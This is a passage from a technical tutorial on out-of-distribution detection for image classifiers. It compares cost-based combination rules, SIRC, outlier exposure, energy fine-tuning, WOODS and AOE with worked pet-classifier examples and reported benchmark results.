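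With $w = 0$, the rule is Chow's rule, and with a very large $w$ it ranks images by the density ratio alone. With an intermediate $w$, it can reject images that one of those two rules would accept. In the earlier one-feature classifier, cats were around −2 and dogs around 2. With a weight of 0.078, the image halfway between them scores 0.57 because it is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the image at 6 scores about 58 because it is far from both groups. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.3, while a typical dog scores about 0.02.

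For a classifier with perfect probabilities, $e$ is 1 minus MSP, so the rule sets an MSP threshold that rises with the image's density ratio $r$. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* derives the same form and describes it this way. In the example with 10% OOD inputs, the threshold is 0.72 when $r$ is 0.25 and 0.86 when $r$ is 2.

### Targets instead of costs

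Many users can't quantify how bad a mistake is, but they can set limits on the share of images accepted. Franc and colleagues also considered a user who must accept at least a given share of ID images and at most a given share of OOD images, and who wants the fewest wrong labels among the accepted ID images. The best score is again $e$ plus a multiple of $r$, and the limits determine the multiple.

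They illustrated this with artificial data for which they knew both quantities exactly. The detector had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With $r$ alone, 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs had wrong labels. A fixed weight of 0.2 on $r$ reduced this to 14.3%, and a weight chosen for these limits reduced it to 13.3%. With $e$ alone, the detector couldn't meet the limits. Using $r$ alone gave a higher AUROC than the fixed weight (0.88 against 0.86), although it let through more wrong labels.

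A later paper removes the OOD share from the formula. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, minimise $(1-\alpha)$ times the error rate among accepted ID images plus $\alpha$ times the share of OOD images accepted, with a minimum share $\tau$ of ID images to accept. The weight on $r$ is then

$$w = \frac{\alpha\,\tau}{1-\alpha}$$

This is convenient when the OOD share is unknown, but a user who cares about total cost still has to account for that share when choosing $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the weight is 0.9. Under the costs in the pet example, that weight would be right only if 56% of inputs were OOD. If the share were 10%, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.08.

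### Estimating the two quantities

The usual estimate of $e$ is 1 minus MSP. Calibration matters even when the user only accepts or rejects images, because the rule adds $e$ to another quantity. If an overconfident classifier gives the example image an MSP of 0.95 when the true chance of error is 0.2, the total at an OOD share of 10% falls from 0.356 to 0.206, and the detector wrongly accepts the image.

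The density ratio is harder to estimate. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, an engineer could train a second classifier to tell them apart. If it gives an image a probability of 2/3 of being OOD, the estimated ratio is (2/3)/(1/3), or 2. Usually, though, the engineer has only a collection of unlabelled uploads, most of them ID. The second classifier then estimates how much more common the image is among uploads than among ID images. If a share $\rho$ of the uploads is OOD, this ratio is

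$$m(x) = (1-\rho) + \rho\,r(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x) = \frac{m(x) - (1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

When $\rho = 0.1$, $r$ is 2 if $m$ is 1.1 and 3 if $m$ is 1.2. An error in $m$ becomes ten times as large in $r$, so the ratio is difficult to learn when OOD images are rare.

The engineer also needs $\rho$, the OOD share. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* estimates it by averaging $m$ over images that could not be OOD. These images have a density ratio of zero, so the average equals $1-\rho$. The experiments used randomly chosen ID images instead, which underestimates $\rho$ if some OOD images look like ID images, because the ID images they resemble then have a ratio above zero.

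Franc and colleagues estimate $\rho$ during training, in a method called POSCOD. Suppose the second classifier sees 1,000 ID images and 1,000 uploads, half of which are OOD. An obvious pet could come from the 1,000 ID images or from the 500 pets among the uploads, so the probability that it came from the ID set is at most 2/3. A standard sigmoid, the function that turns a number into a probability, can rise all the way to 1. POSCOD replaces it with

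$$P(\text{ID set} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + \exp(\theta^\top \phi(x))}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of image features with a constant appended, and $\theta$ and $a$ are learned. In the example, $a$ should be 0.5, which gives the correct ceiling of 2/3. The method then computes $\rho$ from $a$. If the uploads come from the running system, $\rho$ also estimates the OOD share used in the cost rule.

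Both methods depend on the uploads containing the kinds of OOD image that will arrive later. Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns from ID images alone can guarantee a nearly optimal detector for every possible OOD distribution. The same pet photographs could be followed by uploads of cars or of foxes, which require different rules. Detectors built from ID images can still work well, but only by relying on an assumption about what unfamiliar images look like.

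### Sum, product and SIRC

Without OOD images, an engineer can combine MSP with an existing novelty score, such as a distance between features. The simplest combination is a sum, $S_1 + c\,S_2$, where $S_1$ is MSP, $S_2$ is the novelty score (higher for familiar images) and $c$ is the weight. This looks like the optimal rule, but the optimal rule is linear in the density ratio, and a raw novelty score is not a density ratio. The one-feature classifier shows the difference:

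| Feature value | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average dog | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Density ratio | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 23 | 750 |

Distance and density ratio rank these images identically, so they have the same AUROC. But distance rises evenly, while the ratio barely changes among ordinary dogs and then climbs steeply. Adding a multiple of distance therefore penalises a slightly unusual dog too much or a very strange image too little.

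Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) to avoid this problem:

$$S_{\text{SIRC}} = -\left(S_1^{\max} - S_1\right)\left(1 + \exp(-b\,(S_2 - a))\right)$$

$S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$, which is 1 for MSP, so the first factor is 1 minus MSP. The second factor stays close to 1 for familiar images and grows quickly once $S_2$ falls below $a$, and $b$ sets how sharply it grows. By default, $a$ is three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on ID images, and $b$ is 1 divided by that standard deviation, so neither setting requires OOD images.

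Suppose $S_2$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on pets, so $a = 7$ and $b = 1$:

| Image | MSP | $S_2$ | Sum, $c=0.01$ | Sum, $c=0.02$ | Product | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled pet | 0.90 | 9 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 8.1 | −0.114 |
| Mislabelled pet | 0.87 | 11 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 9.6 | −0.132 |
| Car | 0.99 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 4.0 | −0.211 |

The correctly labelled pet should score highest, but the car does when $c = 0.01$ and the mislabelled pet does when $c = 0.02$. No weight works, because ranking the correctly labelled pet above the car requires $c > 0.018$, while ranking it above the mislabelled pet requires $c < 0.015$. SIRC gets the order right because it is largely insensitive to the ordinary variation between 9 and 11.

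The product $S_1 S_2$ also ranks the mislabelled pet first. Xia and Bouganis point out a further weakness, which is that the ranking depends on where the scale of $S_2$ starts. Adding 100 to every $S_2$ changes nothing about novelty, but it moves the car from last place to first.

A plain sum can still help in practice. Franc and colleagues added MSP to KNN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset. AUROC was 0.871 for MSP and 0.896 for both KNN and the sum. When the detector accepted 80% of ID images, the classifier's error rate on those images was 0.68% with MSP, 0.67% with KNN and 0.65% with the sum. These gains are small, and the comparison is biased towards the sum because their evaluation allows a different weight at each point on the ROC curve, including weights that reproduce either score almost exactly.

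### What SIRC gains

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on the same ImageNet-200 classifiers for which energy and ViM had been much worse than MSP at ranking errors. The table shows the AUROC for separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images with a ResNet-50. Here SIRC combines MSP with the feature-based Residual score.

| OOD dataset | MSP | Residual | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 (similar classes) | 85.6% | 44.3% | 85.5% |
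| iNaturalist (plants) | 94.2% | 40.1% | 94.1% |
| Colonoscopy (video frames) | 95.8% | 38.1% | 95.5% |
| Textures | 92.9% | 82.8% | 96.0% |
| Random noise | 89.3% | 91.3% | 98.2% |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 91.0% | 58.5% | 92.6% |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified images, SIRC lowers the average share of OOD images accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%. The AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors falls by less than 0.2 points on all three architectures tested.

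Most of SIRC's average gain in AUROC comes from one unusual dataset, random noise. Over the other eight datasets, the average gain is 0.6 points instead of 1.6. SIRC gives no improvement on close lookalikes, so it wouldn't help the pet classifier with foxes.

Residual fails badly on some datasets, such as the colonoscopy frames, where it tends to give OOD images higher scores than ID images. SIRC still loses only 0.2 points there compared with MSP, because when $S_2$ is high, the second factor in its formula is close to 1 and SIRC behaves like MSP. ViM adds Residual to the energy score without limiting its effect in this way. On the same frames, it accepts 44.6% of the OOD images, while energy alone accepts 14.2%.

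Replacing MSP with negative entropy, a measure of how concentrated the class probabilities are, raised SIRC's average AUROC on OOD images to 93.4%. Entropy alone reached 91.8%, so not all of this gain is due to the combination. The 0.2-point limit on the loss is also measured against the score SIRC starts from, and entropy alone is 0.3 points worse than MSP at detecting errors. The entropy version had a lower total cost than MSP in most of the settings Xia and Bouganis tried, but not when misclassified ID images accounted for nearly all of the cost. The cost rule predicts this, since $w$ approaches zero as OOD images become rare.

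No single novelty score helped on every OOD dataset, so Xia and Bouganis (2024) extended the method to use several at once and added KNN as a candidate in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*. They report that this version, SIRC+, improved results further and made them more consistent across datasets.

### When the linear rule beats SIRC

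SIRC is not optimal when $S_2$ gives the true density ratio. If MSP is exactly 1, SIRC's first factor is zero and the image gets the highest possible score, however strange it is. The linear rule can still reject such an image, because a large $r$ is enough by itself. In practice, this advantage depends on how well the novelty score approximates the ratio.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, one method uses an existing novelty score in place of $1/r$ in the linear rule. The results below are areas under the risk-coverage curve for an ImageNet classifier, so lower is better. Half of the test images were OOD, and accepting an OOD image was penalized three times as heavily as accepting a wrong label. The feature sum adds up the absolute values of an image's features.

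| OOD dataset | MSP | SIRC with Residual | Linear with Residual | Linear with feature sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The linear rule with Residual beat both MSP and SIRC on five of eight datasets and lost to both on the other three. With the feature sum, the linear rule did worse than MSP on all eight. But on a CIFAR-100 classifier, the feature sum worked well and Residual failed on Textures, so an engineer can't assume that a combination that works well on one network will work well on another.

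The paper's other method learns the ratio from unlabelled images. It gave the best result on five of seven datasets when these included OOD images from the test dataset, even when those made up only 10% of the total. When the OOD images came from a different source than the test images, it gave the best result in only three of ten comparisons.

Franc and colleagues compared the linear rule and SIRC more directly on ImageNet, using both raw scores and a ratio learned with POSCOD. At each acceptance rate for ID images, they averaged the error rate among accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted. They reported the area under the resulting curve as a percentage, where lower is better. GradNorm and ASH gave some of the best results among the existing novelty scores.

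| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| MSP and GradNorm, SIRC | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
| MSP and ASH, linear | 18.74 | 13.47 | 6.82 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| MSP and learned ratio, SIRC | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
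| MSP and learned ratio, linear | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

With raw scores, neither form of combination is always better. With a learned ratio, the linear rule performs far better, even though the ratio alone is worse than MSP on four of the five datasets. These results resolve the apparent conflict between the theory, which applies to the density ratio, and Xia and Bouganis's criticism of linear combinations, which applies to raw scores.

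Much of the gap comes from SIRC's default parameters, however. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from labelled OOD images. With default settings, the linear rule averaged 6.1 over the five datasets and SIRC averaged 9.9. When they tuned both on the test images, which is only possible in an experiment, the averages were 5.3 and 6.3, and SIRC was marginally better on NINCO. They also gave SIRC the negative of the ratio, although its exponential is better suited to something like the logarithm of the ratio.

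The learned ratio had an advantage over the other scores because it was learned from images in the same OOD dataset as the test. Half of the unlabelled images were OOD, a far larger share than most systems receive. Some of these datasets also differ from ImageNet in style, so the second classifier may have partly learned to recognise the source of a photograph. An engineer with enough recent uploads has good reason to try the linear rule with a learned ratio, but should test it on kinds of OOD image not found in those uploads. Without such uploads, SIRC is the safer choice because a poor novelty score does little harm to its performance.

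## Training with outliers: the weight on the outlier loss

The methods in the last two sections leave the classifier itself unchanged. An engineer who has images from outside the known classes can also use them in training, as outlier exposure does. Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\right]$$

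The second term is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is lowest when the classifier gives an outlier a probability of $1/K$ for every class. In the three-class pet classifier, a car with probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 has an outlier loss of 2.40, compared with 1.10 when the three probabilities are equal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. The finished detector still uses MSP.

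Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for images, which they chose using separate validation outliers so that accuracy would hardly change. They usually started from a trained classifier and trained it for 10 more passes through the training images.

### The ideal output

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the best output follows in three steps:

1. Take all the training images that look like $x$. For each unit of ID images there are $r(x)$ units of outliers, where $r$ is the density ratio for the training outliers. If $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$, these images contribute to the loss in proportion to
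$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(P(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\,r(x)}{K}\right)\left(-\log p_k\right)$$
2. A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities $p_k$ are proportional to their coefficients.
3. The coefficients add up to $1 + \lambda r(x)$, so
$$p_k^* = \frac{P(k \mid x) + \lambda r(x)/K}{1 + \lambda r(x)} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{P(k \mid x) - 1/K}{1 + \lambda r(x)}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proved an equivalent result, in which $1/(1+\lambda r)$ is the probability that the image is ID when there are $\lambda$ outliers for every ID image. A weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a third of all images being outliers.

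Suppose a pet classifier has ten classes. The table shows the ideal confidence for a clear pet, an ambiguous pet and an outlier that looks very much like one of the classes.

| Image | Top class probability | $r$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ID image | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Ambiguous ID image | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Outlier | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

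The gap between the clear pet and the outlier grows from 0 to 0.26 and then to 0.54, while the confidence on both pets falls. The outlier still ranks above the ambiguous pet at $\lambda = 0.5$ and falls below it when $\lambda$ passes about 0.77.

The gap peaks near $\lambda = 4.5$ and shrinks to 0.13 at $\lambda = 100$, because every confidence approaches 1/10 as the weight grows. The three images stay in the right order, but very large weights can damage the ranking of ID images. For example, an unusual pet with a top class probability of 0.95 and a density ratio of 0.2 has much higher confidence than the ambiguous pet when $\lambda$ is small, but lower confidence once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6. A user who rejects low-confidence images to catch wrong labels would then reject the unusual pet, whose class is clear, before the ambiguous one.

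ID images with the same density ratio always keep the same order by confidence. This may be why outlier exposure harmed error detection less than most of the other methods in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The weight also matters little for images that plainly differ from the known classes. If a car is 100 times as likely among the outliers as among the pets, its ideal confidence is already 0.12 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

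Accepting images whose ideal score $p^*_{\max}$ is at least $t$ is the same as applying the linear cost rule with a weight of $\lambda(t - 1/K)$ on the density ratio. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore implies an assumption about how common OOD images are and how harmful it is to accept them.

### Why accuracy can change

The outlier loss adds the same amount, $\lambda r/K$, to every class's numerator, so the ideal classifier predicts the same class at any weight. The weight may still change a real classifier's predictions, for at least two reasons.

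The top class's lead over the second shrinks by a factor of $1 + \lambda r$. If a pet has a probability of 0.60 of being a cat and 0.35 of being a rabbit, the lead is 0.25. With $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, it falls to about 0.04, and a small estimation error can reverse the two classes. Outliers from the web are likely to overlap with the in-distribution classes, since a large web collection will contain some cats and rabbits.

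A network also has limited capacity and uses the same features to classify images and to detect outliers. If it learns to ignore a fur texture because foxes have it, it may lose a feature that helped it recognise dogs. But the extra images may also help the network learn better features, which can improve classification.

Measured changes in accuracy from training with outliers are mostly small. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 95.1% with outlier exposure, while a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 77.2% with either. Zhu and colleagues report one of the larger drops, two percentage points for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

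### Which outliers help

In the original tests, outlier exposure raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet. The outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive images.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. Cutting the web images to 50,000 made almost no difference. But a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly benefited when the outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in just ten classes. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.

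Artificial outliers worked less well than real images. A network exposed to training images with added noise learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real images raised it to 97.2%. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved results on the hardest test images but slightly worsened them on noise.

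### Energy fine-tuning

Outlier exposure changes the class probabilities to mark an image as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues train the energy score instead. With higher scores meaning more familiar, their extra loss is

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{ID}} - S(x))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\, S(x) - m_{\text{OOD}})^2\right]$$

ID images should score at least the upper margin $m_{\text{ID}}$, and outliers should stay below the lower margin $m_{\text{OOD}}$. With margins of 10 and 4, a pet that scores 8 adds $(10-8)^2 = 4$ to the loss, and a car that scores 5 adds 1. A pet at 12 and a car at 3 add nothing. The full objective is ordinary cross-entropy plus 0.1 times this loss. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two groups, but the scores themselves then drifted during training.

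The paper's margins appear to be swapped, so anyone who copies them should check the order. In its opposite sign convention, the candidates are −3 to −7 for ID images and −15 to −27 for outliers. With those values, an ID image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without any penalty.

The ideal solution has a property that outlier exposure lacks. The network can shift an image's energy score without changing its class probabilities, so the two parts of the objective needn't compete. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal network keeps the true class probabilities and has an energy score of

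$$S^*(x) = m_{\text{OOD}} + \frac{m_{\text{ID}} - m_{\text{OOD}}}{1 + r(x)}$$

if the ID and outlier terms count equally. The weight of 0.1 doesn't appear in this result. It only affects which goal a real network favours when it can't fully meet both.

With margins of 10 and 4, the clear pet and the ambiguous pet both get an ideal energy score of 9.7, and the outlier gets 7. This score separates outliers from pets but doesn't indicate which pets the classifier is likely to mislabel. MSP still distinguishes the two pets, at 0.95 for the clear one and 0.60 for the ambiguous one, so a user who wants only right answers would need both scores.

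On a CIFAR-10 classifier, energy fine-tuning lowered average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. The six OOD datasets in this test contained textures, scenes and house numbers, none of them close to the known classes. The advantage also depends on how the two methods are trained. Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned the energy network for 10 epochs but trained the outlier-exposure network for 100, and got a mean FPR95 of 18.6% for energy and 15.2% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, their energy network lost almost four points of accuracy.

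### WOODS: constraints in place of a weight

An engineer rarely knows what $\lambda = 0.5$ will cost in accuracy. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, in which the user states the acceptable cost directly. It also needs no clean set of outliers, only unlabelled images from the running system, some ID and some OOD. The method trains the network to accept as few of these images as possible, subject to two limits:

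- The loss for rejecting known ID images must be at most $\alpha$.
- The classification loss on labelled images must be at most $\tau$.

The first limit prevents the network from rejecting everything, so the only way to accept fewer uploads is to reject the OOD images among them. Suppose half of the uploads are OOD and the detector must accept 95% of pets. If it accepts 60% of all uploads, pets account for 47.5 percentage points and OOD images for 12.5, so it accepts 25% of the OOD images. To lower the total to 50%, it would have to accept only 5% of the OOD images.

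WOODS enforces each limit with a weight that rises while the network violates that limit. Training adjusts these weights, so the engineer does not have to set them. The paper reports that WOODS beat earlier methods when the test contained the same kind of OOD images as the uploads, and that the trained networks stayed within the limits.

### A test on plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared these methods on photographs of apple leaves. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, labelled each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The dataset contained 15,675 images. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. For WOODS, Shah mixed these outliers with about as many unlabelled leaf images.

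The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the five classes, and AUROC on three OOD datasets.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no retraining | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
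| Outlier exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| WOODS | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |
| Extra class for outliers | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The baseline classifies leaves well, but by these figures a flower scores higher than a leaf more often than not. (Elsewhere Shah gives the AUROC on flowers as 0.58, which is close to 1 minus 0.415, so one of the two may have a reversed sign. Either value is poor.)

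Energy fine-tuning has the best detection apart from the extra class, but it lowers balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. This raises the balanced error rate from 6.6% to 7.7%, or by about a sixth. Outlier exposure doesn't reduce accuracy, but it improves detection less. At the strict FPR95 threshold on flowers, it does worse than the five separate outputs (84.7% against 74.5%), even though those use no outliers. Shah doesn't specify which group the 95% refers to, so these two figures can't be compared with FPR95 values from other papers.

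Part of the gain from retraining was already available in the original network. Shah scored flowers by the distance between their features and those of the five nearest training leaves. This gave an AUROC of 0.81 on the baseline network, almost as high as outlier exposure. After energy fine-tuning, it rose to 0.98, so the training had changed the features as well as the score.

The extra class, outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning all train on the same 1,600 labelled outliers. Shah nevertheless treats the extra class as an upper limit instead of a competitor because it uses labelled outliers. The starting weights and the loss differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but an engineer with such outliers has good reason to try an extra class.

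Near-perfect results from 1,600 outliers also suggest that the test was easy. All the ID images are orchard photographs from one dataset, and none of the OOD images come from it. A grower is more likely to upload pear leaves or an apple disease missing from the list, and the study includes neither.

Training was often unstable. With a large $\lambda$ and a high learning rate, outlier exposure made the classifier's predictions on leaves nearly uniform. This was a failure of optimisation, because apple leaves are presumably very rare in ImageNet-O, so $r$ is close to zero for them and the ideal solution would not make their predictions nearly uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training from scratch can beat fine-tuning, but training from scratch did not converge reliably on these roughly 10,000 training images.

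WOODS was the hardest to train. At first, the weight on one of its limits grew beyond 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the weight at 5, slow its updates and relax $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1. Replacing one weight with limits had created several new settings to tune. Shah expects WOODS to do better in real use because uploads would contain a higher share of OOD images than the half used here, but for most systems the share is probably much lower.

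The study covers one dataset and one small network, with limited tuning and no error bars, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. It also didn't measure how well the scores rank the classifier's own errors.

### Softer targets for outliers: AOE

Outlier exposure gives every outlier the same target. A school bus should be equally unlike a cat, a dog and a truck, even though it clearly has more in common with the truck. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that this "over-softening" of predictions on outliers discards useful information. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure, sets the target for each outlier from the network's own logits, divided by a temperature $T$:

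$$q_T(x) = \text{softmax}(v(x)/T)$$

If the school bus has logits of 4 for truck, 1 for cat and 0 for dog, its probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At $T = 2$, the target is 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, which is less confident but keeps the truck first. As $T$ grows, the target approaches the uniform distribution. The network learns $T$ during training, and the finished detector doesn't use it. One loss term pulls the target towards uniform, and another pulls the prediction towards the target. In the experiments, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then declined.

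These are the results for ResNet-18 classifiers, as FPR95:

| ID dataset | OOD images | MSP, ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

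AOE beats outlier exposure in every row, mostly by around two points. The largest gain, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, is almost nine points, but it falls to about one with a Wide ResNet. AOE is also slightly more accurate on in-distribution images (86.5% against 85.8% on ImageNet-200).

The explanation is less well supported than the results. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between the mean scores of ID and OOD images, but an upper bound doesn't determine the gap that a trained network reaches. They also tried random soft targets, which contain no information about buses and trucks. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, these lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's gain, though the results varied by several points between runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding identical targets. They acknowledge that AOE has little advantage when the outliers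 have nothing in common with the known classes.

Training with outliers doesn't always give the best results. LogitNorm, which trains without them, had an FPR95 of 25.3% on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, well below both methods in the table. On near-OOD images, its FPR95 was 57.8%, worse than both.

### Outliers that differ from what arrives

The main objection to these methods is that a classifier may learn to reject its training outliers and little else. The ideal solution does not rule this out, because $r$ compares ID images only with the training outliers. If neither set contains anything like a fox, the formula is undefined for a fox, and the network's output depends on how it generalises.

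Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with OpenImages photographs as the training outliers. The table gives FPR95 on images from OpenImages and from sources not used in training.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages (training source) | 63.7% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| | CelebA (faces) | 76.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
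| | SVHN (house numbers) | 47.9% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages (training source) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| | SVHN (house numbers) | 75.5% | 47.4% | 39.5% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

The objection holds for close lookalikes but not for plainly different images. Training on OpenImages, which consists of ordinary photographs, also greatly improved the detection of house numbers. But for the CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure made the detection of the similar CIFAR-10 images four points worse, and energy fine-tuning made it 12 points worse. This decline isn't visible in the average over six datasets, which improved from 67.6% to 35.0% with outlier exposure.

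The networks may have partly learned to recognise which dataset an image came from. OpenImages presumably includes many cars and dogs, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should accept, but the energy-tuned network rejected almost 99% of the OpenImages test images.

Near-OOD results look much better in Wan and colleagues' tests, where outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 lowered the average share of near-OOD images accepted as in-distribution from 54.8% to 30.7%. That average covers CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers were other Tiny ImageNet classes. A detector that rejected every Tiny ImageNet image and accepted 61% of the CIFAR-10 images would get the same average. The gain was only two points on ImageNet-200, where the near-OOD images are SSB-hard and NINCO and the outliers are the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes.

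How the detector combines its outputs also matters when the training outliers are a poor match for the unfamiliar inputs it receives. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with a separate output for the probability that an image is ID. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, this output alone accepted 95.3% of CIFAR-10 images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, which is no better than chance. Multiplying it by the classifier's top probability reduced this to 82.7%. On house numbers, however, the product accepted 37.3% of images, compared with 10.8% for the separate output alone. They recommend the product as the safest choice when the engineer doesn't know which inputs will arrive.

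Their product has another advantage over outlier exposure, which they illustrate with one-euro coins. One side of the coin shows the country that issued it, and the other side is the same everywhere. Given a photograph of the common side, a classifier of countries should assign every country the same probability. Outlier exposure teaches it to do the same for a poker chip. No value of $\lambda$ can separate the two, because $P(k \mid x) = 1/K$ for the coin, which makes the ideal output $1/K$ at every weight. With a separate output for novelty, the coin still ranks above the chip. Otherwise, a collector looking for unfamiliar objects would have to sort through ordinary coins.

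## Setting the parameter and reporting the result

Almost every method so far has a number that someone must choose, whether a temperature, a clipping percentile, a mixing weight or the weight on an outlier loss. The best value depends on the network and on the images the detector has to reject, so an engineer has to try several. A procedure that works for any of these parameters has seven steps:

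1. State which images the detector must reject. For the pet classifier, these might be cars, foxes and mislabelled pets.
2. Before seeing any results, fix the largest acceptable loss in accuracy and in error AUROC compared with the untreated classifier.
3. Set aside ID images for validation, and collect OOD validation images from classes and sources that the final test doesn't use.
4. Try a range of values, including one that switches the method off. Recompute the threshold for each value, because the parameter changes the scale of the scores.
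5. Discard the values that break the limits and choose the best of the rest. If the best value lies at the end of the range, extend the range.
6. Freeze the parameter, the threshold and the code.
7. Run the final test once. If someone changes the parameter after seeing the result, those test images have become validation images, and the next test needs new ones.

The separate test is necessary because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Suppose five parameter values all have a true FPR95 of 55%, and the engineer's measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The lowest of the five measurements would average about 52%, and the lowest of 80 would average about 49%. A real sweep tests all the values on the same images, so their errors are similar and the bias is smaller.

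### A constructed sweep

Suppose the pet classifier uses clipped features for both its scores and its labels, and a sweep over the clipping percentile gives these invented results:

| Percentile | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 90.0% | 88.0% | 62% | 40% |
| 99 | 90.0% | 87.0% | 58% | 28% |
| 95 | 89.7% | 85.0% | 55% | 18% |
| 90 | 89.0% | 81.0% | 57% | 12% |
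| 80 | 87.5% | 76.0% | 64% | 20% |

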